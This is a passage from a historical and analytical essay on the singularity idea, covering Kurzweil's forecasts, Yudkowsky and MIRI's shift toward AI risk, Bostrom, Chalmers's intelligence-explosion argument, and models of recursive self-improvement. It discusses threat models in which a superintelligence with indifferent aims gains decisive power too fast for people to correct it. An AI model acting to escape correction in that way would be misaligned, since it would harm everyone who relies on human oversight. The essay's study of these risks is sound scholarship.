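### What the 2024 book kept and changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates. The New Republic's *The Prophet* found him even more confident of them than before. He again warned that if people fail to handle the new technologies safely, "our very survival is in question".

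Kurzweil also narrowed the law itself. In 2001 he applied it to every evolutionary process. In 2024 he stated it for information technologies, saying that they get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. He also reduced the change he predicted for 2045. He had often said that people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, but he now wrote "many millions-fold".

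The most important change is in Kurzweil's curve for the price of computing. In 2001 he stressed that the data for his 49 machines curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, which he took as evidence of double exponential growth. In his 2024 book he plots machines from 1939 to 2023 and describes the trend as a roughly straight line. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, which is a doubling every sixteen months. Kurzweil now gives that figure, but he had earlier said every year. The formula he fitted in 2001 gives an increase of about 220,000 times for the same period.

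Growth was very fast, but only about a twentieth of what Kurzweil had forecast. He kept his date of 2045, although with a doubling every sixteen months, the table's last column would describe a year between about 2059 and 2072, depending on which figure is used for the early 2030s. Ten times the spending would bring that year forward by only about four and a half years.

### S-curves and milestones

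Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster who contributed to *Singularity Hypotheses* (edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues), objects that real growth follows S-curves. An S-curve starts out like an exponential, is steepest halfway up and then flattens towards a limit.

Kurzweil uses a story about lily pads to show how suddenly exponential growth can overtake people. The owner of a lake sees lily pads covering less than 1 per cent of it, goes away for a few weeks and returns to find the whole lake covered and the fish dead. Seven doublings were enough, since they multiply the pads by 128. The story also shows a problem with extrapolating such growth, because the pads stop doubling once the lake is full, and nobody could have worked out the size of the lake from the early numbers of pads.

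Modis also objects to the "knee of the curve", the stage at which Kurzweil says an exponential trend becomes noticeable and then explosive. An exponential curve has no such stage. Any ten doublings, plotted to fit on a page, will look nearly flat at first and shoot up at the end. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s.

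Kurzweil had an answer to the first objection. He agreed in 2001 that each individual technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he argued that when progress in one technology levels off, another takes over, as had already happened four times in computing. He thought physical limits would not matter for another century or two. The four earlier changes are real but limited evidence that a fifth will follow. Kurzweil expected the next technology to be three-dimensional circuits, with carbon nanotubes a strong candidate. Computing has kept getting cheaper since then, but nanotubes had no part in it, and AI runs mostly on silicon chips that do many calculations in parallel.

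The dispute over milestones concerns a much longer curve, which Kurzweil used to argue that the great steps in history come closer and closer together. The first cells took billions of years and the changes of the Cambrian period tens of millions, while the World Wide Web took only a few years. Critics replied that the curve depends on who chooses the steps. People remember the recent past in more detail, so almost any list of important events gets crowded towards the end. Someone listing such events in 1900 might well have found history speeding up towards 1900.

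In the 2005 book Kurzweil answered with fifteen lists of events from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, all of which showed acceleration. This makes it unlikely that he simply picked events to suit himself, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by all the compilers.

Modis had gathered thirteen such lists for a 2002 paper, "Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change", and fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them. He preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline. His fit also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life, a conclusion that a list of milestones can't support. The same points can support a singularity or a slowdown, so they are weak evidence for either.

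### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They concentrated on software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways they thought the software could be developed: understanding the brain scientifically in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch.

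Allen and Greaves thought the first was unlikely by 2045 because of what they called the "complexity brake". In the passage Walsh quotes, they say that the better scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They thought duplicating a brain would not avoid this problem, and compared it to simulating a bird's flight, an example Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also uses. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy is not enough, because you also have to know how the parts work together.

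Kurzweil's model assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. But if the computing needed to find each new piece of knowledge rises in proportion to how much people already know, this added difficulty cancels the gain from greater computing power, and knowledge grows by the same amount every year. If the difficulty rises more slowly than that, growth falls somewhere between linear and exponential.

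Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he parodied. He repeated that the brain's design is limited by the size of the genome. As an example of rapid progress in software, he said that computers became about 43 million times faster at solving one standard optimisation problem between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. This was a good reply to the idea that software always lags, although it concerned a well-defined mathematical problem rather than the understanding of a brain.

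Both sides have since been partly right. Neuroscientists still have no detailed theory of human thought, as Allen and Greaves expected, and nobody has reverse engineered a brain. But the third way, building something from scratch, has gone much further than Allen and Greaves foresaw. Engineers trained very large neural networks on huge amounts of text without first understanding the brain or, for the most part, what happens inside the networks. Cheap computing made this possible, which supports Kurzweil's emphasis on hardware. He points out in his 2024 book that a dollar bought 2.8 billion times as much computing in 2016 as in 1969, when an influential book turned researchers away from neural networks.

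### How his predictions have done

Kurzweil assessed his own 147 predictions for 2009 and claims that 86 per cent were right, according to *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*. That figure includes predictions he judged "essentially correct" as well as those he judged entirely correct.

Kurzweil's predictions are often hard to score. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he forecast that by 2009 "computers will disappear", glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, and fast wireless internet would be available everywhere. By 2009 wireless internet was common in rich countries, though not everywhere, and people still looked at screens. The score depends on whether the forecast is counted as one prediction or three.

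Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the forecasts in the 1999 book into separate statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a scale from true to false. They rated roughly half of the statements about 2009 true or mostly true, a respectable score for specific claims made ten years ahead but well below the 86 per cent Kurzweil claimed. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for the forecasts about 2019, volunteers rated more than half simply false.

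Kurzweil's forecasts have been more accurate for computing than for biology and devices. In 2001 he wrote that engineers could train massively parallel neural networks to understand language, that computers would read on their own by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. This fairly describes how companies now build language models. According to a list in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, he also forecast that computers would be able to simulate the entire human brain by 2025, which they cannot do. The scanning robots he expected by 2030 are far from ready. The slower progress in biology and devices matters for his 2045 forecast, because merging with machines depends on biology and surgery as well as on chips.

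### The 2029 date in December 2026

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machines by 2029 long looked eccentric. He notes in the 2024 book that a 2018 survey of AI experts gave an overall forecast of around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029.

Whether Kurzweil turns out to be right depends on which of his definitions you use. The easiest is the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted by text for five minutes with a person and with the AI model GPT-4.5, and they took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time.

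Kurzweil has a harder version of the Turing test in mind. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $10,000 that a computer will pass it by the end of 2029. Under their rules, three judges each spend two hours with every candidate, machine or human, and can ask about almost anything. The machine must also hide any superhuman abilities, since solving any mathematical problem instantly would give it away. Still, with three years left and AI improving so quickly, Kurzweil looks more likely than Kapor to win.

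He has also predicted more than this for 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that a machine will match people at every human activity. His account of the human level includes artistic talent, responding properly to emotion and moving physically through the world. As of December 2026, no machine does all of this. Models can prove famous theorems but lack a plumber's manual skill. If METR's trend for mostly software tasks continued to the end of 2029, models would be doing jobs that take a person about seventeen years, but the trend is weak evidence about physical work. Most of the experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute would think 2029 much too early even for mental work. On this wider definition, the date is possible but far from certain.

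If machines reach human-level intelligence by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, that would do little to confirm his prediction of a singularity in 2045. It would show that machines can reach that level on their own, as Vinge and Good also expected. Kurzweil's singularity requires people to merge with machines, and there has been much less progress toward that.

### How the word spread

In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University on a NASA site in California. The organisation, which awards no degrees, began with a summer programme on fast-moving technologies and later sold courses to executives. Many of them learned the word "singularity" there as a name for accelerating change in business.

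The documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009) followed Kurzweil. In February 2011, *Time* ran an article about him with the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". That October, just after Allen and Greaves published their criticism, hundreds of singularitarians met in New York for the Singularity Summit, according to Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*. In the thriller *Transcendence* (2014), Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose colleagues upload his mind to a computer. Kurzweil later appeared in conspiracy narratives.

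In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) writes that Kurzweil's audacity "firmly planted" the idea of the singularity in the minds of intellectuals, and that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky prepared the public over many years to see a singularity in the success of ChatGPT. Donoho thinks this is the wrong explanation for the progress in AI, which he credits to researchers who share data and code and compete on the same problems. He also misstates Kurzweil's date for the singularity as around 2030, which is close to Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. Kurzweil's date for the singularity is 2045.

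## From hastening the singularity to studying its risks, 1996 to 2014

Yudkowsky first wrote about the singularity in 1996, nine years before Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He got the idea from Vinge, and at the time he wanted the singularity to happen as soon as possible. Donoho writes that later, after Kurzweil had spread the idea, Yudkowsky and the readers of LessWrong, a discussion site he founded, drew attention to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

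Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group interested in life extension, nanotechnology and copying minds into computers. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) told the list that discussing life after the singularity was futile. He offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

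### The exchange of September 1998

Robin Hanson, an economist then working on health policy at Berkeley, thought discussions of the singularity made no progress because many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so no single view received enough criticism. In September 1998 he tried to get the Extropians to focus on Vinge's version. A later selection preserves fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

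Vinge had suggested that progress would speed up because computers can run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson replied that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Over the past century, computing had become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer, answered that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking to matter, and that they would make up most of it within a few decades. Even then, said Hanson, growth at the current rate of computing would mean a doubling about every two years, which might not be fast enough for what Vinge had in mind. (It would still be extraordinary, since the world economy was taking roughly twenty years to double.)

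Finney also questioned the prediction horizon, and with it the common argument that humans can predict nothing about a superhuman mind because it will be to them as they are to insects. He argued that a butterfly copes with people reasonably well by avoiding all large animals, and that people might similarly be able to predict a few simple things about minds they could never understand. Research on AI risk later came to depend on predictions of this limited kind.

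Vinge replied on 16 September. He reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. He also ranked the possible outcomes. He put a very hard takeoff first, spread over a network of many small processors. His second was that no singularity happens, because people never learn to manage such complicated software.

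Hanson gave up, writing that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge was not willing to defend his opinions on how soon or how fast they would come. This was a little harsh, because in 1993 Vinge had given reasons for his dates. But a prediction horizon does not imply any particular speed of change, so anyone who expected a sudden change needed a separate argument.

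The closest thing to one that Hanson had seen was a passage in "Staring into the Singularity". Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years until about 2035, when computers reach the human level and take over the research. The next doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the one after that takes one year, the next six months, and so on. This is hyperbolic growth, as in von Foerster's population formula, and it makes computing power infinite in about 2039.

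Hanson asked whose thinking was supposed to set the pace. If it was all of humanity's, the doubling time should have shrunk as the population tripled after 1930, but it had not. If it was only computer engineers', their growing numbers should have had the same effect. He asked whether anyone on the list had figures for this.

Economists have since collected some evidence. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so that keeping up the same pace takes more and more researchers. This supports Hanson, though not completely, because twice as many engineers may duplicate each other's work, while a team that thinks twice as fast does not have that problem. The faster team would still have to wait for factories and experiments.

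Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage to illustrate feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He expected the actual process to be faster, because the passage left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that once technology can increase intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, and human history is no longer a guide.

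Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that such a loop already existed, since engineers use each generation of chips to design the next. He could not see why it should become explosive rather than exponential. Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson did not settle this, because feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion.

The week after he turned 19, he said he thought he could produce a superhuman AI within five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He believed the singularity would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it", and expected it between an hour and a year after the AI was built.

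### A plan to finish by 2010

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post from the same month, Yudkowsky (1998) describes how he came to the idea. He borrowed a book by Vinge from the library, read one sentence about history reaching a singularity, and knew how he would spend the rest of his life. At first he was sure that the superhuman "Powers" would be ethical and would therefore keep him alive and make him one of them.

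By 1998 he was still sure they would be ethical but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He accepted that everyone might die, himself included. He reasoned that humanity would die out some day anyway, and that it might not be so horrible if it did so while giving birth to something greater. He said his dedication would hardly change if the probability of such outcomes were anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent.

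Yudkowsky noticed that superintelligence might kill everyone, but he didn't treat this as a reason for caution until several years later. He trusted a mind so much more intelligent than humans to have good reasons for whatever it did.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set a deadline of 2010, preferably 2005. The plan was to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and overtake people through recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he thought that a war fought with nanotechnology, tiny machines built atom by atom, could wipe out the human race, and that a superhuman AI could prevent such a war if it were built first.

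Under Yudkowsky's plan, volunteers would write the basic software in the open, as they had for the Linux operating system. An industry would grow around it, selling AI that helped programmers find bugs, and a non-profit institute would pay for the rest. He thought supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI and evade any regulations that passed. Some laws might force the project to move to Australia or China. He also hoped for "no fad television programs about the Singularity".

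He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By September he had declared much of the plan obsolete because he now thought a small private team could build the seed AI.

In its tax filings, the institute said its main purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI with benevolent goals. According to a notice in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, from April 2001, the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity", and it had begun to promote Friendly AI to other projects.

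The founders therefore set out to bring about superintelligence sooner, but they had some concern for safety from the start. Yudkowsky later recalled that at the time he had recommended Friendly AI as a precaution, in case a superintelligence did not turn out to be good by itself.

### Why he changed his mind

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky recalled the argument for trusting a superintelligence that he had made when he was young. He had reasoned that people use intelligence to work out what is right, and that nobody can explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee, so a mind far more intelligent than a human's would also be far more moral. He came to regard this as an embarrassing mistake.

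In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces the change to a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The story involved a device that brought about a particular outcome through physics alone, without thinking. He had treated human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, one with foresight and the other without it. The device gave him a third case, and he asked what all three had in common. Each pushes the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process.

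On this view, an intelligent machine needs a model of which actions lead to which results, and a ranking of those results. More intelligence improves the model, which makes the machine better at bringing about the results it ranks highest, but it doesn't change the ranking. A stronger chess program finds better moves, but it still selects them only to win. A superintelligence could likewise know exactly what people consider right and have no reason to do it.

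Self-improvement would not correct the aims either. Yudkowsky gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he would know that taking it would lead him to kill. An AI that could rewrite itself would have a similar reason to keep its original aims. If one machine went through an intelligence explosion first, its aims could permanently determine the future.

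Most goals that leave people out would be bad for people, because land, energy and atoms are useful for almost any purpose. Yudkowsky now saw that his 1997 design would have wiped out the human race. It would have kept turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, including computers and stores of energy, without ever having a goal to use them for.

The argument makes a good case that a machine can be highly intelligent and have terrible aims. To show that this is likely, you also need to know how a machine gets its aims. Yudkowsky thought nobody would find good aims by accident. But engineers do not choose aims at random, so the size of the danger depends on how well their methods work. In the early 2000s, nobody knew what those methods would be.

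A reader called Roko, later known for the "basilisk" thought experiment about a punishing superintelligence, objected that not every mind is an optimisation process. He said that his own was not, and that he had seen no evidence that minds which modify themselves tend to become optimisation processes. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not pursue a single fixed ranking, but kept to his conclusion.

His account is more reliable on his reasoning than on dates. He wrote it some years after the events and warned that he was unsure of their order, or even of the year. He places the change after a paper he wrote in 2002, but a reader who had followed his work at the time remembered most of it happening about a year earlier.

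The institute was also slow to change how it described itself. An April 2004 blog post, *The Singularity Institute*, quotes it as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". According to Timelines Wiki, its stated mission changed in 2007. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

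### The Summits and the new name

In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became an important donor. Tyler Emerson, its executive director, started the Singularity Summit, which ran annually from 2006 to 2012. AI researchers, futurists and members of the public attended, some interested in Kurzweil's curves and others worried about an intelligence explosion.

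The institute's researchers also looked for an academic audience. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, recalls that they presented their work to philosophers of computing in Barcelona in 2009. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion premise by premise.

Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, acquired the Summit in December 2012. As part of the deal, the Singularity Institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) cited market research to explain the choice. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan", and that a general name would still fit if the work changed.

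The institute had already handed its courses on rational thinking to another organisation, and with the Summit gone it planned to do only research. In February MIRI described this as a move away from "movement-building".

The announcement said that staff and supporters had positive associations with the word "singularity". Others were more critical. In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a reader welcomed the new name because "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers weird associations. Yudkowsky advised people to forget the word. He said that it had had a much narrower meaning when he helped to found the institute, and that the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. The institute needed a new name in 2013 because of the sale, and it probably chose such a plain one because of this discomfort with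 the old word.

The word "singularity" was also disappearing from titles. Hanson and Yudkowsky had resumed their argument on a blog in 2008, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists one of Yudkowsky's posts as "Optimization and the Singularity". MIRI later published the debate as a book. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes what appears to be the same text under the title "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion".

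### Bostrom's book and the robot films

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, had also taken part in the Extropians' discussions. In 2014, when he was head of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he published *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller and influenced many people in technology and politics. The book mostly avoids the word "singularity". On the second page, Bostrom complains that people have used it in many confused senses and that it has acquired associations with techno-utopia and the end of days. He prefers the terms "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence".

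Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, find the same motive in others. Kurzweil had called the singularity humanity's "destiny" and traced it back to the beginning of the universe. This looked like mysticism to some people who took superintelligence seriously, so they stopped using the movement's language.

Fisher and Severini doubt that changing the language removed the singularitarian assumptions. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about when superintelligence would arrive and relied instead on surveys of experts, which pointed to human-level machines by the middle of the century. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey organisers had run, and people who expect such machines are more likely to answer questions about them. Fisher and Severini think the answers probably reintroduced singularitarian ideas.

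The suspicion about the dates is reasonable, though they do not show how many respondents held such ideas. It matters less for the rest of Bostrom's case, because a superintelligence that would be dangerous in 2050 would also be dangerous in 2100.

Hollywood caused a different problem by making "singularity" a synonym for a robot uprising, Eden writes. In the *Terminator* films, a malevolent AI sends robots to hunt people down, and in *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity. Critics then attacked such plots as if researchers had proposed them, and some even attributed them to authors who had carefully distanced themselves from such ideas.

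According to Eden, most serious authors reject the idea of a machine uprising because it assumes machines would have a human hatred that nobody has any reason to build in. They instead stress the danger of indifferent machines. A machine that covers farmland with solar panels for power would starve people without wishing them harm.

Eden also blames the word "singularity" itself, which can refer either to machines that surpass people or to people who become superhuman by merging with technology. Many authors consider the first to be one of the greatest threats to human existence, while supporters of the second regard it as the end of disease and ageing. Eden keeps the word but wants writers to say which meaning they intend.

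### What the research kept

Fisher and Severini trace the idea back further than von Neumann. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal production. He later applied it to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

They think Vinge's 1993 paper set the pattern for later arguments, including those of people who would never call themselves singularitarians. The paper combined accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion and competition that nobody could stop. Vinge treated the result as inevitable, while Bostrom thought it likely if technology kept advancing and superintelligence was possible.

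Yudkowsky was an important link between the early enthusiasm for the singularity and the study of its risks. Even *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a post that questions how far people should trust his forecasts, credits him with many of the first arguments about AI risk. These arguments began among people who longed for the singularity, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to check which parts of the old idea they still rely on.

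Good's idea of an intelligence explosion remained central, as did the expectation of a single decisive transition. *The Plan to Singularity* had defined success as the existence of at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. By 1998 the Extropians were discussing Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a single power with no rivals.

Researchers largely stopped using Kurzweil's curves to set dates, and they no longer counted on people merging with machines in time. They also gave up the strong form of the prediction horizon, since nobody can study the risks of something they can't predict anything about. The largest change was that they no longer assumed a superintelligence would be good.

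They had dropped that assumption but still expected an explosion and a single transition, so they concluded that people must solve the problem of control beforehand. A machine that gained decisive power within days would leave no time to correct its aims. The conclusion is much weaker if the change takes decades or if many machines of similar ability keep one another in check, because people could then learn from early failures. Yudkowsky wrote a parody of the 1998 debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which Hanson prophesies that the singularity will come at "a rapid but knowable pace, like all other revolutions".

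## The argument in premises, and how it stands up

In 1998, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about one step in Good's argument, the step from a machine that can design a better machine to a runaway series of them. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the whole argument in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, and his argument doesn't depend on accelerating change or a prediction horizon.

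Chalmers defines three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
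4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban or unwillingness. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition narrow. If a defeater were anything that could prevent a singularity, the argument would show only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

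"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, a far more cautious timeline than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. If the argument failed, he expected it to fail because people or machines chose not to go on. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that their government would not try to prevent such machines, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build them first.

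### From one level to the next

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to reproduce its workings in another machine. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may have evolved only by extraordinary luck, since only places where it did evolve have anyone to ask how likely it was. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, agreed to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Engineers have since come most of the way there through machine learning, without copying a brain or rerunning evolution.

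Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that is easy to improve so that it makes more intelligent ones. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Emulating a brain has a similar limit, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

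This premise has held up well so far. According to Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself*, the length of software task that the company's models could complete rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. But the models did not pass through Chalmers's levels in order. They overtook people at proving theorems while they were still far behind at manual work.

Premise 3 covers the intelligence explosion. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designers by some proportion, and better at designing machines by the same proportion, it can build a successor that exceeds it by at least that much, and the successor can do the same. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis doesn't have to hold for ever. With gains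 of 10 per cent a generation, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations, and a superintelligence would then exist even if the thesis failed afterwards.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley offered a parody in which a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects one, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and pupils' brains have limits. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form can't make the original convincing. The original depends on whether proportionality holds for machines that design machines. Twenty-six commentaries on Chalmers's paper appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*,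 and he was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on this question.

### When each gain makes the next one harder

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that machines may approach the human level and disputes only the claim about growth. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing its research effort about eighteenfold.

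Chalmers had seen the problem of diminishing returns and thought it perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind. In his example, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. He replied that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences in the result. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance.

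Thorstad answers that the Turing example is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were at least as intelligent but designed no computers. Both criticisms are fair. They remove Chalmers's evidence for proportionality, but they don't show that proportionality is false.

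Research on almost anything gets harder, and that alone doesn't stop a feedback loop, because the researchers in this loop are getting better as well. A small model shows what matters. Suppose AI does all the research on AI, and each doubling of its capability doubles the speed at which it does that research. Each doubling also makes the next one harder by a fixed factor, h, so that it takes h times as much work. Each doubling then takes h/2 times as long as the one before. If the initial doubling takes a year, the times in months are:

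| Work for each new doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the last | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | under 4 years |
| 2 times the last | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 3 times the last | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 | 113 years |

Ten doublings increase capability about a thousandfold. When h is 1.5, the doublings speed up so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many fit into four years, which is hyperbolic growth. When h is 2, capability grows exponentially, without an explosion. When h is 3, progress slows but never stops, and the tenth doubling takes 38 years.

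So progress speeds up when h is smaller than the factor by which each doubling speeds up research, and slows down when h is larger. That factor need not be 2, and if doubling capability made research only 1.4 times as fast, progress would slow down even in the top row of the table.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the same comparison in different terms. He divides the effort that goes into improving a system by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. In his example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. One reason Bostrom expects low difficulty is that a machine could be given more text, such as the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that this would help but argues that a single large addition of data is no reason to expect many rounds of improvement.

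The history of chips gives a rough idea of how large h can be. Research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years while the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more work than the last, and h was about 1.14. Thorstad points out that even a small rate of decline adds up to a very large decline over many cycles. That is true if the researchers stay the same, and in the chip industry they largely did. Faster chips did not make engineers much more intelligent, so companies had to keep adding engineers. If the chips did the thinking, each doubling would buy more thought for the same money, and a loop with an h of 1.14 could easily run away. But this figure is for transistors, not intelligence, and nobody has a trustworthy one for AI research. The model also assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time.

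### Chips, power stations and experiments

Thorstad next objects to that assumption. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and no machine is likely to speed up all of them thousands of times overnight. Walsh adds that the speed of light and the theory of computation limit every machine. Some problems get harder so quickly with size that exponential improvements in computers can't keep up, and no computer can solve certain others at all.

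Chalmers has a good reply to the objection that intelligence has ultimate limits. It would be a surprising coincidence if the human brains that evolution produced were close to the highest intelligence that physics allows. Even a machine whose ideas were no better than people's could produce them much faster. He imagines one that does in a second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years. A machine could also surpass people without solving impossible problems, by finding better approximate answers than they do.

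None of this helps with delays along the way. If, in the top row of the table, a tenth of the initial research time is spent on things that better thinking can't hurry, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the first six doublings take 12, 9.9, 8.8, 8.6, 9.5 and 11.7 months, and later ones keep getting longer. Ten doublings then take almost fifteen years instead of under four. Progress speeds up over the first three doublings in both cases, though, so an observer with only rough measurements would find it hard to tell a runaway from a burst that was about to fade.

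In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked how easily a laboratory can make up for scarce computing power with more or better researchers. If it can do so easily, millions of AI systems doing research could keep improving the software on existing chips; otherwise, they would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and computing power could replace each other fairly well. When they accounted for experiments having to grow with the leading models, the result reversed, and each was of little use without the other. Whether a software-only explosion is possible depends on which model is right, and the data did not settle that.

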